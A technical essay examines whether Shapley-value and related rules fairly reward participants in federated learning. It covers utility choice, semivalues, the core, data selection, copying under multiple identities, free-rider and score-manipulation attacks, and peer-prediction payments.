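Greedy active estimation halves the error in all three settings, but it improves the ranking only when some participants hold more kinds of digits than others. With IID data of equal size, both methods' rankings are about as good as random ones. The exact values are probably almost equal in that case, so even a tiny sampling error can swap two participants. Publishing a ranking would then be misleading, and paying everyone the same would be fairer. Each method used 1,300 sampled marginal contributions, although ten participants form only 1,024 coalitions.

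## Is the Shapley value the right standard of fairness here?

Even exact, repeatable Shapley values would not settle what is fair, because a consortium's members could reject one of the axioms or the utility function. They could also point out that anyone who has a trained model can copy it for free, unlike the money and gloves in Shapley's examples.

### Which utility function?

Most papers score participants by accuracy or loss, but a consortium may also want a model that treats groups alike or withstands bad inputs. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* scored the same participants with four utility functions:

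- Accuracy.
- Reliability: the share of predictions that stay the same when random noise is added to the input.
- Resilience: the share of correct predictions that an attacker fails to change with small, deliberate alterations.
- Fairness, in the sense of demographic parity: one minus the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts a given outcome.

The tasks used census records, small photographs and film reviews. Groups of 4 or 20 participants trained for ten rounds on IID or non-IID data, and each experiment ran five times. The server scored the last nine rounds with GTG-Shapley and leave-one-out. For the photographs, fairness meant treating a set of greyscale images like the coloured ones. The film reviews had no fairness score.

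No participant did best on every criterion. The table shows the rank correlation between the accuracy scores and the other scores for GTG-Shapley on non-IID data.

| Task | Participants | Fairness | Reliability | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 4 | −0.162 | −0.152 | −0.127 |
| Census records | 20 | −0.040 | −0.042 | −0.036 |
| Photographs | 4 | −0.096 | −0.320 | −0.386 |
| Photographs | 20 | 0.009 | −0.043 | −0.031 |
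| Film reviews | 4 | n/a | 0.306 | 0.237 |
| Film reviews | 20 | n/a | −0.016 | −0.010 |

The study's conclusion that the criteria are largely independent is too strong. Reliability and resilience had a correlation above 0.5. With four participants, 11 of the 16 correlations with accuracy (including those for IID data) were larger than 0.1 in absolute value. Most of these values could be chance, however, because two random rankings of four participants typically have a correlation of about 0.6, positive or negative, and averaging five repetitions only reduces this to about 0.26. The near-zero correlations for 20 participants are also hard to interpret. Scores that consist mostly of noise would produce them too, and GTG-Shapley was very noisy in the label experiments described earlier.

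Another problem with paying for these criteria separately is that a model giving the same answer to every input is perfectly reliable, resilient and fair by these definitions. On the photographs, reliability and resilience were about 0.9 after the first round, when the model had learned little, and later fell to between 0.05 and 0.3. The participants who taught the model most may therefore have scored worst, which could explain the negative correlations.

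Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that additivity makes it easy to combine criteria. If the members give accuracy 70% of the weight and fairness 30%, a participant's combined score is 70% of its accuracy score plus 30% of its fairness score. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, use this to test whether the weights change the ranking. They plot each participant's two scores as a point in a plane. Choosing the weights then means choosing a direction, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. For example, a participant with 6 for accuracy and 1 for fairness ranks above one with 4 for both only if accuracy has more than 60% of the weight. The members should probably agree on the weights before they see the scores, because afterwards everyone will know which weights favor them.

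People who agree on the goal can still disagree on how to measure it. Tamine and colleagues calculated Shapley values for individual training examples twice, first using accuracy and then using the F1 score, a common alternative that balances missed cases against false alarms. Kendall's rank correlation between the two sets of values was 0.95 on one dataset, but −0.19 on Titanic passenger records and −0.47 on credit data. A correlation of −0.47 means that the two measures ranked nearly three quarters of all pairs in opposite orders. Scores for whole participants may be more stable, but a consortium should check whether they are.

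### Giving up efficiency

Efficiency is the axiom machine-learning researchers reject most often. Kwon and Zou (2021) argue in *Beta Shapley* that the scores don't need to add up to the model's accuracy, because finding bad data only requires a ranking.

Rules that keep the other axioms are called semivalues. They have the form

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} p_k\, \bar\Delta_i(k),$$

where $\bar\Delta_i(k)$ is participant $i$'s average marginal contribution to coalitions of $k$ others. The weights $p_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. This requires a slightly stronger null-player axiom, which says that a participant who adds the same amount $c$ to every coalition must score $c$.

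The common semivalues differ in how they draw a random coalition for participant $i$ to join. Each other participant joins the coalition independently with probability $q$. Drawing $q$ uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value, as in Owen sampling. Setting $q = 1/2$ makes every coalition equally likely and gives the Banzhaf value, while $q = 1$ gives leave-one-out. Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley draws $q$ from a beta distribution, with density proportional to $q^{\beta-1}(1-q)^{\alpha-1}$. A larger $\alpha$ favours small coalitions and a larger $\beta$ favours large ones.

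The table compares these rules in the three-party example. The Banzhaf values are the plain averages over all coalitions that came up earlier.

| Rule | Weights for 0, 1 and 2 others | A | B | C | Total | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 1) | 10/15, 4/15, 1/15 | 46 | 46 | 20 | 112 | 18% |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 107.5 | 30% |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 35 | 35 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
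| Beta(1, 4) | 1/15, 4/15, 10/15 | 22 | 22 | 38 | 82 | 46% |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 67% |

All five rules satisfy the axioms other than efficiency, yet C's share ranges from 18% to 67%, so those axioms alone hardly restrict how a consortium divides its money. Kwon and Zou also prove that two semivalues with the same total in every game must be identical, so the Shapley value is the only semivalue that always distributes exactly the full amount. A consortium could rescale the Banzhaf values to add up to 100, but the scaling factor changes from game to game. The rescaled scores would therefore no longer be additive, and the members would lose the simple way of combining accuracy with fairness.

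Kwon and Zou favour small coalitions for a statistical reason. One more example hardly improves a model that already has plenty of data, so the example's measured contribution is mostly noise. They tested this on datasets of 200 examples, 10% of them mislabelled. Clean and mislabelled examples made clearly different contributions to small training sets, but the difference disappeared in sets of more than 150. This is a good reason to use Beta(4, 1) for finding bad examples. It is less convincing when the players are five hospitals, because one hospital can make a large difference even when added to the other four. In the three-party example, Beta(4, 1) would cut C's share from 30% to 18% because it gives little weight to what C adds to A and B together.

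### Are Banzhaf rankings more robust?

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, recommend the Banzhaf value because random variation in training affects its rankings less than the Shapley value's. Even if one participant adds on average at least $\tau$ more than another to coalitions of every size, errors in the measured utilities could reverse their order. Wang and Jia define a rule's safety margin as the length of the shortest vector of errors, across all coalitions, that could do this. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue.

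Their intuition is that an adversary who wants to change a ranking would alter the utilities of the coalitions with the most weight. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so there is no especially good target. As a multiple of leave-one-out's margin, the Banzhaf margin is $2^{n/2-1}$ and the Shapley margin is

$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{n-2} 1/\binom{n-2}{k}}}.$$

| Participants | Shapley | Banzhaf |
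|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 13 | 512 |

The Banzhaf value's advantage is very large for big groups but small for a typical consortium. With three participants it has no advantage, because both rules always give the same differences between scores; A leads C by five points under either. With five participants, if each coalition's accuracy has an independent error of two points, the difference between two scores is typically off by 1.0 point under Banzhaf and 1.2 points under Shapley. With ten, the errors are about 0.2 points under Banzhaf and 0.5 under Shapley.

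Wang and Jia scored 20 images from CIFAR-10, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the random choices made during training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out. This is a much harder test than ranking hospitals, because a single image has a tiny effect on a neural network.

More stable rankings also aren't always more useful. When Wang and Jia looked for mislabelled examples in 13 datasets, the Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on eight and worse on four, with one tie. Tamine and colleagues found that Banzhaf rankings usually depended less on the choice between accuracy and F1. On the credit data, the correlation between the accuracy and F1 rankings was 0.87 for Banzhaf and −0.47 for Shapley, but on another dataset it was 0.40 for Banzhaf and 0.67 for Shapley.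 In *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, Li and Yu found that other fixed values of $q$ sometimes give more robust rankings than 1/2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about the worst possible error, and real training errors may follow a pattern that suits another rule.

For large groups, the Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate. The server can form each coalition by tossing a coin for each participant, then use every sampled coalition to score everyone. A participant's score is the average utility of the coalitions that include it minus the average utility of those that don't. A server ranking a hundred phones therefore has good reasons to consider Banzhaf scores, but five companies dividing a fixed sum have little reason to give up efficiency for them.

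### Rewards that anyone can copy

A consortium can give every member the full model without making anyone's copy worse, whereas three people dividing 100 euros can't each have the full amount. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, therefore replace efficiency with two conditions. No party can receive a model worth more than the one trained on everybody's data, and at least one party must receive that full model. The researchers also want each party to get a model at least as good as the one it could train alone.

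Their simplest scheme gives the full model to the party with the highest Shapley value, $\phi^*$, and scales the other rewards in proportion. In their two-party example, the parties' data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together. The first party adds 7 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. The second party adds 5 or 1, so its Shapley value is 3. The first party receives the full model, worth 8, and the second receives one worth $8 \times 3/5 = 4.8$, which is less than the 5 it would get by training alone.

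To correct this, Sim and colleagues introduce a parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1:

$$r_i = \left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi^*}\right)^{\rho} v(N).$$

With $\rho = 1$, rewards are proportional to the Shapley values. Lower values of $\rho$ bring the smaller rewards closer to the full model. In the example, the second party gets 5 when $\rho$ is about 0.92 and 6.2 when it is 0.5. At $\rho = 0$, both get 8, which maximises the total benefit but gives a party no extra reward for contributing better data. The ranking stays the same for any $\rho$ above zero, so the fairness conditions don't determine how large the differences should be, and the parties have to negotiate $\rho$.

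Sim and colleagues also avoid the need for a shared test set. They point out that two hospitals may never agree on one, because one may care most about predictions for women and the other about predictions for young patients. Their utility function is information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters. In Gaussian regression models with fixed settings, however, information gain depends on the inputs but not on the labels, so a hospital that entered random diagnoses would score as well as a careful one. Sim and colleagues assume that all parties are honest.

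To produce a model of a given value, a trusted central party collects everyone's data and adds noise to the labels from every party except the recipient. The recipient's own labels stay clean so that the recipient can't improve the model by retraining on them. In some experiments on diabetes and housing data, about 15% of the resulting models predicted worse than the recipient's own model would have. The method also isn't federated, because the parties hand over their data. Xu and colleagues apply a similar idea to federated learning by sending lower-scoring participants fewer entries of each update.

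Deliberately giving lower-scoring participants a worse model is hard to defend in medicine, because those hospitals' patients would get worse predictions even though a better model exists. Supporters can reply that hospitals may not share costly data if everyone gets the same reward. But a consortium with money could give all its members the full model and use cash to compensate for differences in their contributions.

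Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, keep the scheme but change how it measures contributions. They replace the difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ with the relative improvement

$$\frac{v(S \cup \{i\})}{v(S)} - 1,$$

or zero if $v(S)$ is zero. They argue that raising a weak model from 10% to 20% can matter more than raising a strong one from 90% to 92%, and that the ordinary Shapley value rewards the second improvement more. This is a mistake, since ten points are more than two. The ordinary value already credits the first improvement five times as much, and the ratio makes it 45 times as much.

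Filter and colleagues' version can hurt smaller contributors, though they expect it to help. In Sim and colleagues' example, it reduces the second party's reward from 4.8 to 1.9 at $\rho = 1$. In the three-party example, it reduces C's reward from 86 to 35, because A and B each get so much credit for raising C's 10 points to 90. Filter and colleagues also simulated seven participants and report that the smallest ones did better under the ratio. But by their own formulas, the smallest participant's reward at $\rho = 1$ would be about 13% of the largest, compared with 22% under the ordinary value.

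Their theoretical point is stronger. The ratio-based value satisfies the fairness conditions of Sim and colleagues, with two slightly weakened, so those conditions do not single out the Shapley value. The uniqueness theorem therefore no longer determines which rule to use when the parties can copy the reward.

### Could some members do better on their own?

A payment scheme can follow the Shapley axioms and still give some members a reason to leave. Game theorists study this with the core, the set of payments $x_i$ that distribute exactly $v(N)$ and give every coalition at least what it could earn alone:

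$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \quad \text{for every coalition } S.$$

The Shapley value can lie outside the core, the set of payments that no group could improve on by leaving. In Shapley's glove market, one person owns a left glove, two others each own a right glove, and a pair sells for a dollar. The Shapley value gives the left glove's owner and either of the others about 83 cents together, but those two could leave and sell their pair for a dollar. The only payment in the core gives the left glove's owner the whole dollar, because the other two can undercut each other. Many people would consider that less fair than the Shapley value. The core reflects what members can demand by threatening to leave, which may differ from what they deserve.

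The Shapley value always lies in the core if the game is convex, meaning that a participant's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. In machine learning, marginal contributions usually do shrink, because additional data help less when the model already has a lot. If they never grow, no participant's Shapley value can exceed what that participant would achieve alone, so the Shapley value lies in the core only if the participants' contributions don't overlap at all.

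The three-party example has an empty core because A, B and C could earn 50, 50 and 10 alone, a total of 110, but the full group has only 100 to distribute. A's Shapley value is 35, less than the 50 it could earn alone. If the points were money, A and B should not have joined.

The best reply is that every member can use the full model, whereas money would have to be divided among them. A keeps a copy of the full model, worth 100 points, and gives up only the model it could have trained alone, worth 50. Suppose each point is worth 1,000 euros a year to every member with a copy, and the members don't compete. A coalition's total yearly benefit is then 1,000 euros times its accuracy times its number of members. A and B together would gain 120,000 euros, either of them with C would gain 180,000, and all three would gain 300,000.

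The Shapley values of this game are about 96,700 euros each for A and B and 106,700 for C. Since everyone already has a model worth 100,000, A and B should each pay C about 3,300. These payments lie in the core, so no subgroup would gain by leaving. C moves from last place to first because A and B both benefit from the 40 points it adds. A consortium whose members all use the model should therefore think carefully before dividing accuracy as if it were income. If the members instead sell a single model to an outside customer, the original calculation makes more sense, but with revenue as the utility function.

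Sim and colleagues adapt stability to model rewards without side payments. A group has a reason to leave only if every member would get a better model. In the three-party example with $\rho = 1$, A and B receive the full model and C receives one worth 86. No subgroup has a reason to leave, because A and B already have the best model and C could only reach 10 alone. In other games, lowering $\rho$ far enough makes the full group stable, as long as adding data never makes a model worse.

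When the core is empty, a consortium that must divide money can still use the least core, which minimises the largest complaint. A coalition's complaint is the amount by which what it could earn alone exceeds what its members are paid. Tamine and colleagues list the least core as an alternative for valuing data that gives up additivity. Under the Shapley value, A and C get 65 between them but could earn 90, so their complaint is 25. Paying A and B 30 each and C 40 reduces the largest complaint to 20, the lowest possible. C gets the most because the strongest threats to leave involve C.

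### High scores can pick the wrong team

Researchers often choose training data by keeping the examples or participants with the highest Shapley values. This can fail even when the values are exact. Suppose the consortium in the three-party example has room for only two members. A and B have the highest Shapley values, but they are the worst pair to choose, because together they reach only 60 points, while either of them would reach 90 with C.

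*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* explains why no method that uses only the scores can reliably prevent such mistakes. A game with $n$ players has $2^n - 1$ utilities, one for each nonempty coalition, but only $n$ Shapley values, so many different games have the same values. The paper proves that, for any two datasets and any list of Shapley values, there are two utility functions that have those values but rank the datasets in opposite orders. If any utility function is possible, a test that uses only the Shapley values can't guarantee better results than guessing.

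The paper illustrates this with a federated learning example in which the test set contains equal amounts of data from three sources. In one scenario, participants 1, 2 and 3 each hold data from a different source, so every pair reaches two thirds of the maximum accuracy. In another, participants 1 and 2 both hold data from the first two sources, and participant 3 holds data from the third. Participants 1 and 2 together reach two thirds of the maximum, but 1 and 3 reach all of it. All three participants have a Shapley value of one third in both scenarios, so the values don't show whether participant 3 is indispensable.

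This theorem covers every possible utility function, including ones that no learning algorithm would produce. The paper also identifies cases in which selection by Shapley value is optimal. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never makes any training set worse, the clean examples get the highest values. Selection by Shapley value is also optimal for every group size if a coalition's utility depends only on the sum of its members' weights and a higher sum never lowers the utility.

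The paper's experiments fit this explanation. When the researchers flipped many of the labels, training sets chosen by Shapley value came close to the best of 50,000 random sets or beat it. On clean data, they were at best slightly better than an average random set. Shapley values can therefore help a server find a participant with corrupted labels, but they are a poor guide for choosing among honest hospitals.

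Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, reply that the information is still there if the server doesn't average it away. Their method, NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value $\phi_i(v_t)$ for each validation example $t$, where the utility $v_t$ is 1 if the model classifies that example correctly and 0 otherwise. This takes almost no extra time, since measuring accuracy already requires checking every example. NASH then builds a training set $M$ one item at a time, each time adding the item that most increases

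$$-\sum_t \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(v_t)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The exponential makes further credit for a validation example less valuable once the set already has plenty, so the method looks for data that help with the remaining examples. Simply averaging the separate values would achieve nothing, because by additivity the average is the ordinary Shapley value.

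In the second federated scenario, participants 1 and 2 share the credit for test examples from the first two sources, and participant 3 gets all the credit for those from the third. For any positive $\lambda$, NASH selects participant 1 or 2 first and then participant 3, which is the right team.

Tian and colleagues tested NASH on tabular data and on language models, including Llama-2-7B. In their main experiments, it chose better training sets of every size than random selection or ordinary Shapley values did. It also improved selection with Banzhaf values, which had the same weakness. Their theory assumes that a training item never helps with a validation example in one coalition but hurts with the same example in another. They found few violations when selecting individual examples, but a whole hospital's data could more easily help in one coalition and hurt in another.

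The selection problem is a weaker objection to using Shapley values for payment. If two hospitals have identical data, splitting the credit between them is reasonable, even though a consortium with limited room should admit only one. A small consortium that calculates exact Shapley values also doesn't need them to choose its members, because it has to measure the utility of every coalition anyway and can look up the best one.

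## Can participants manipulate their scores?

Suppose two participants hold the same data, and any one copy of it is worth 1. A second copy adds nothing, so each participant has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one of them registers under two names, there are three identical players with 1/3 each, and that participant collects 2/3. With $k$ identities, it collects $k/(k+1)$, so nine identities would bring in 90% of any payment divided by Shapley value.

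The Shapley axioms let a dishonest party raise its score by joining as several participants, although Geimer and colleagues suggest that this risk makes the axioms particularly important in federated learning. Efficiency sets the total at 1 and symmetry gives identical players equal shares. Under any rule with both properties, a party that joins as $k$ participants therefore gets $k/(k+1)$ when one other participant holds the same data. The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this, because a copy still adds 1 to the value of a coalition that lacks the data. The same arithmetic discourages mergers. If three hospitals hold identical data and two of them merge, their joint share falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

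### What a copy is worth

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) analyses the general case, assuming that a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the data and that marginal contributions shrink as coalitions grow. In any joining order, a participant with several identities earns credit only when the first of them arrives. Adding identities tends to make that arrival earlier, when the data contributes more. Han and colleagues prove that the participant's total Shapley value never falls as it adds copies, and that it approaches the value its data would have alone. The first copy brings the largest gain.

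The three-party example shows who loses when someone does this.

| Registrations | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone registers once | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| A registers twice | 41.7 | 25.8 | 32.5 |
| A registers very many times | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| C registers twice | 37.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| C registers very many times | 45 | 45 | 10 |

When A registers twice, B loses nine points because its data overlap with A's, while C gains a little. If C registered twice, it would lower its total score, because it adds 10 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes later, and a second registration makes it more likely to come first. A clinic with rare cases therefore has less to gain from false identities than a large hospital with common cases.

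In practice a copy can also change the model. FedAvg weights each registered dataset separately, so if A registers twice, its data count twice in the average.

### Payment rules that do not reward copying

Han and colleagues also derive a test for whether a payment rule is robust. When a participant adds copies of itself, the weight on small coalitions in its total pay must not increase. The Shapley value fails this test. If one of three players registers twice, the weights on its contributions to coalitions of zero, one and two honest players change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

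Under the Banzhaf value, participants don't gain by duplicating their data under extra identities. With $k$ identities, a participant's total is $k/2^{k-1}$ times its original value, so two identities earn the same as one, three earn 75% as much and four earn half. Leave-one-out doesn't reward duplication either, since duplicated data score zero. Han and colleagues also propose a "robust Shapley value", which reduces the weight of each small coalition to that of a medium-sized one. It keeps symmetry, additivity and the null-player property, but the scores add up to less than the full total. In the three-party example, A and B would get 26.7 points each and C 28.3, leaving 18 points unassigned.

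Robustness requires paying out less than the full total. For the earlier example of two participants with identical data, the next table lists the copier's pay first, then the honest participant's.

| Copier's identities | Shapley | Banzhaf | Robust Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.33 and 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.38 and 0.13 | 0.25 and 0.08 |

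The robust rules remove the copier's profit, but the honest participant loses more under them than under the Shapley value. If the consortium rescales the scores to divide a fixed sum, a copier with two identities gets two thirds of it under all three rules. No rule can treat identical players alike, always pay out the whole sum and make copying unprofitable.

Han and colleagues tested the rules on forest-cover records and two image collections, using centrally trained models. In every setting, the copier's share of all payments grew under Shapley values but not under Banzhaf or robust Shapley values. The honest participants did not hold the copier's exact data, so copying presumably took less from them than it does in the table. Leave-one-out scores varied with the randomness of training because each score depends on a single comparison.

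A dishonest participant can also alter its copies slightly to avoid detection. If an altered copy adds at most $\varepsilon$ to any coalition that already contains another copy, then the total score of $k$ altered copies is at most $k\varepsilon$ higher than that of $k$ exact copies.

For a few hospitals or companies, the simplest protection is to check members' identities and allow each organisation one registration. They could then keep the efficiency axiom. A server that recruits phones can't easily do this, which is another reason to prefer Banzhaf values for large groups if there is no fixed sum to divide.

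### Free riders

A free rider takes part without doing useful training. The simplest kind sends an update of all zeros. With fixed weights, its per-round Shapley value is zero. If the server averages over each coalition instead, the zeros dilute the other updates, as the weaker update did in the earlier example. If nine honest participants each send an update that would reduce the loss by 10 points alone, and the reduction is proportional to the size of the step, the free rider scores about −1.9 points and the others score about 1.2 each. Cosine similarity is undefined for a zero update, so a server that uses it needs a separate rule for this case.

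A less obvious free rider sends back the previous round's global update, which any participant can calculate from the last two global models, with a little noise added. In the one-parameter model from earlier sections, the shared value moves by 3, then 1.5, then 0.75, always in the same direction, so a repeated update would get a perfect cosine score of 1. It would also get a positive score on a validation set as long as moving in that direction reduces the loss.

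In *ACE*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) used this trick as a baseline in experiments with ten participants. The free rider was the participant who had scored lowest when everyone was honest. Under FedAvg, repeating old updates changed the final accuracy by less than one percentage point in all nine combinations of dataset and data distribution, so a consortium can't expect to notice one free rider by watching the model's accuracy. But the trick did not always raise the free rider's rank. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs from 200 classes, the free rider stayed in last place when participants were scored by the validation accuracy of their own models.

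Free riders also benefit from noisy scores. In the experiment described earlier, GTG-Shapley gave participants with random labels nearly the same share as those with perfect labels. Participants who expect almost the same payment whether or not they clean their data have little reason to clean it.

### Predicting the next global update

The ACE attack improves on repeating old updates by predicting the next one. The attacker keeps the last few global models, uses them to estimate how the global update is changing, and sends the predicted update as its own. When the prediction looks unreliable, it sends the previous global update instead. The attacker receives the global models, as every participant does, and knows which scoring method the server uses, but it doesn't see the other participants' data or updates, the validation set or its own score. Xu and colleagues report that the attack also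 works when the attacker doesn't know the scoring method.

They tested ACE on five methods: the federated Shapley value, leave-one-out, the validation accuracy of each participant's model (CFFL), and two cosine methods, one of which was the gradient-reward scheme discussed earlier. Pejo and colleagues describe the study as limited to a cosine score, overlooking the other three methods. With non-IID data, ACE gave the attacker a higher score than any of the baselines did. On Tiny-ImageNet, it moved the attacker from last place to second under CFFL.

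A better rank doesn't necessarily earn the attacker much more money. The table shows the attacker's share of the total score on CIFAR-10, first with honest training and then with ACE. RFFL is the other cosine method.

| Participants' data | Validation accuracy (CFFL) | Cosine score (RFFL) |
|---|---|---|
| IID, equal sizes | 9.9% → 10.5% | 9.6% → 19.2% |
| Different sizes | 8.6% → 10.6% | 4.5% → 19.6% |
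| Different numbers of classes | 7.9% → 11.5% | 9.6% → 18.9% |

Under CFFL, all ten participants have similar scores, so moving from the bottom of the ranking to near the top raises the attacker's reward by less than half. Under the cosine score, the attacker gets almost twice an equal share. A good prediction of the average update can be closer to the average than any honest update, because each honest update reflects the peculiarities of one participant's data.

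Xu and colleagues prove that when the server takes a weighted average, an attacker can raise its cosine score above any other participant's by making its update large enough, because the average then consists mostly of that update. Making the update 2.5 times as large added only one or two percentage points to the shares in the table. The gradient-reward scheme rescales all updates to the same length, which should prevent this form of the attack.

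ACE also takes much less time than honest training. On CIFAR-10, an attack took 0.004 seconds per round, compared with 1.10 seconds for ordinary training. Some of the study's detailed results show final accuracy more than 1% below the best result, although the study reports that it stayed within 1% in every setting. Compared with honest training, accuracy fell by up to 1.4 points. In some settings where participants held different numbers of classes, it rose by almost four points, probably because the prediction replaced an update from poor data.

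Five existing defences were worse at finding the attacker on CIFAR-10 than picking participants at random, even when the server knew how many attackers there were. Four flag updates that differ from the rest, but the attacker's update is close to the middle. The fifth, FoolsGold, flags participants whose updates are too similar to each other, but the attacker doesn't imitate any particular participant. A server could instead flag updates that are unusually close to the average. This would also flag an honest participant with a large, representative dataset, so it could justify an inspection but not a penalty.

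ACE needs other people to keep training. If everyone sent predictions, no new information from the data would reach the model.

### Raising one's own score or lowering a rival's

Pejo and colleagues studied a much better informed attacker, one that has the server's validation set and sees everyone else's updates before choosing its own. An attacker could get this information if one company runs the server and the others can check only the scoring, or if a participant intercepts the network traffic. They call this a hypothetical worst case. Their experiments used five participants, FedAvg and two scoring methods, GTG-Shapley and leave-one-out.

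In the first attack, the attacker searches for the update that maximises its own score. On ADULT, a set of census records, with IID data and an attack in every tested round, the attacker's GTG-Shapley score rose by about 236% and its leave-one-out score by about 2,120%. The second percentage is much larger because the original leave-one-out score was tiny. The absolute increases were similar, at 0.0044 for GTG-Shapley and 0.0037 for leave-one-out in units of loss. But the percentages matter if payments are proportional to scores. If the other four participants started at the same level and their scores didn't change, the attacker's share would rise from 20% to about 46% under GTG-Shapley and 85% under leave-one-out.

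This attack needed the full validation set, so memory limits allowed Pejo and colleagues to run it only on the smaller ADULT dataset. With non-IID data, the GTG-Shapley score rose by 39%.

In the second attack, the attacker tries to lower one rival's score while limiting the damage to the model. The attack needed only 1% to 3% of the validation set. The table shows the average change in the rival's score when the attack covered all tested rounds.

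| Data | GTG-Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| ADULT, IID | 1.7% | 5.2% |
| ADULT, non-IID | 0.9% | 263% |
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 965% | 174% |
| Fashion-MNIST, non-IID | 36% | 63% |

A fall of more than 100% makes a positive score negative. The percentages are unstable, and the 965% figure has a spread of 1,160 percentage points. Pejo and colleagues found it easier to single out a rival when participants had different kinds of data, but on ADULT the effect on GTG-Shapley scores was negligible either way.

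Lowering a rival's score is also a poor way to make money. The attacker's own score fell by more than the rival's in every case, and under GTG-Shapley the other participants often gained. Repeating the attack raised the model's loss so much that anyone monitoring it would notice. A company might still attack anyway to drive a competitor out of the consortium.

Both attacks become harder if the server keeps the validation set secret and makes participants commit to their updates before seeing anyone else's. A sudden jump in a participant's score is weak evidence of cheating by itself, because changing the aggregation rule can also shift scores substantially.

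### Is it an offence if the model improves?

The update that raises the attacker's score also tends to reduce the model's loss, so Pejo and colleagues question whether self-promotion is an attack. They conclude that the participant "does deserve the elevated score" because its update is better by the measure everyone agreed on.

This is convincing only if the improvement is real. An attacker who optimises against the validation set may improve the model on those examples alone. The consortium can check this with a second test set that no participant has seen. If the gain disappears there, the attacker has contributed nothing of value and has also made the other participants' scores unreliable.

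If the gain remains, whether the consortium should pay for it depends on its source. A participant who legitimately owns data like the validation set contributes something useful and should be paid for it, but one who obtained the set through a leak is selling the consortium its own data. If an attacker also saw the other participants' updates before submitting their own, it is unfair to compare the attacker's score with those of honest participants, who didn't have that advantage.

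The accuracy gains under ACE are an even weaker justification, because they are measured against the poor update the attacker would otherwise have sent. Payment should depend on how the model would perform without the attacker, and a prediction made entirely from earlier global models brings no new data to the group.

### Paying for agreement

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* proposes a different kind of payment, which needs neither a labelled test set nor coalitions. Its mechanism, KFCA, belongs to a family called peer prediction, which pays people when their reports agree more often than chance would explain. Participants report on many small tasks. In one version they label shared public examples, and in the other they report whether each parameter of their update is positive or negative. For a task $t$, participant $i$ and a randomly chosen peer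 $j$ with reports $r_i$ and $r_j$, the payment is

$$\mathbf{1}[r_i(t) = r_j(t)] - \mathbf{1}[r_i(t') = r_j(t'')],$$

where $t'$ and $t''$ are two other tasks and each bracket counts as 1 if the reports match and 0 otherwise. The second term removes the reward for agreeing by luck. Someone who gives the same answer to every task matches the peer equally often in both terms and earns nothing on average.

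If there are two equally common answers, honest participants have an error rate of $e$, and a fraction $\lambda$ of participants deliberately report the opposite of what they found, an honest participant earns on average

$$(1 - 2\lambda)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - 2e(1-e)\right)$$

per task. With 20% errors and no dishonest participants, this is 0.18. If 30% of participants lie, it falls to 0.072, and at 50% it reaches zero. With more than two answers, the tolerable fraction depends on which mistakes people make.

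The guarantee that honest reporting earns the highest reward also requires that matching reports occur more often than they would by chance, and that every mismatch occurs less often. Participants' errors must also be independent given the correct answer. An older version, Correlated Agreement, rewards any statistical association, so a participant who reverses every answer can earn as much as an honest one, whereas KFCA penalises this reversal.

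In tests that fine-tuned language models in four subject areas, honest participants earned between 0.21 and 0.45. Those who sent reversed updates earned between −0.37 and −0.46, and those who sent zero or random updates earned about zero. A participant who replaced a quarter of its update with random values earned roughly half the honest reward, although the formula predicts three quarters. In tests on handwritten digits, KFCA also came closer on average to exact Shapley values than Correlated Agreement did, and it used far less computation.

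These are good results against simple free riders, but participants who sent their own update from two to five rounds earlier, or kept sending their first one, still got part of the honest reward. This is a problem for the theory because it assumes that someone who doesn't work has no useful information, whereas everyone in federated learning has the earlier global models.

An ACE-style prediction could therefore earn more than honest training. Suppose honest reports are wrong 20% of the time, but a prediction of the average is wrong only 5% of the time because individual errors cancel out. The predictor would match an honest peer on 77% of tasks and earn 0.27, while an honest participant would earn 0.18. The experiments did not include this attack, which a consortium should test first.

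KFCA also pays little for unusual knowledge. With very uneven digit data, the honest reward was only 0.039, so payments might need to be much larger to cover the cost of training. If one participant has only examples of one class and another has only examples of a different class, both earn nothing. The paper describes this as correct because neither can confirm the other's reports. But a consortium that invited a clinic for its rare cases would not be paying the clinic for them.

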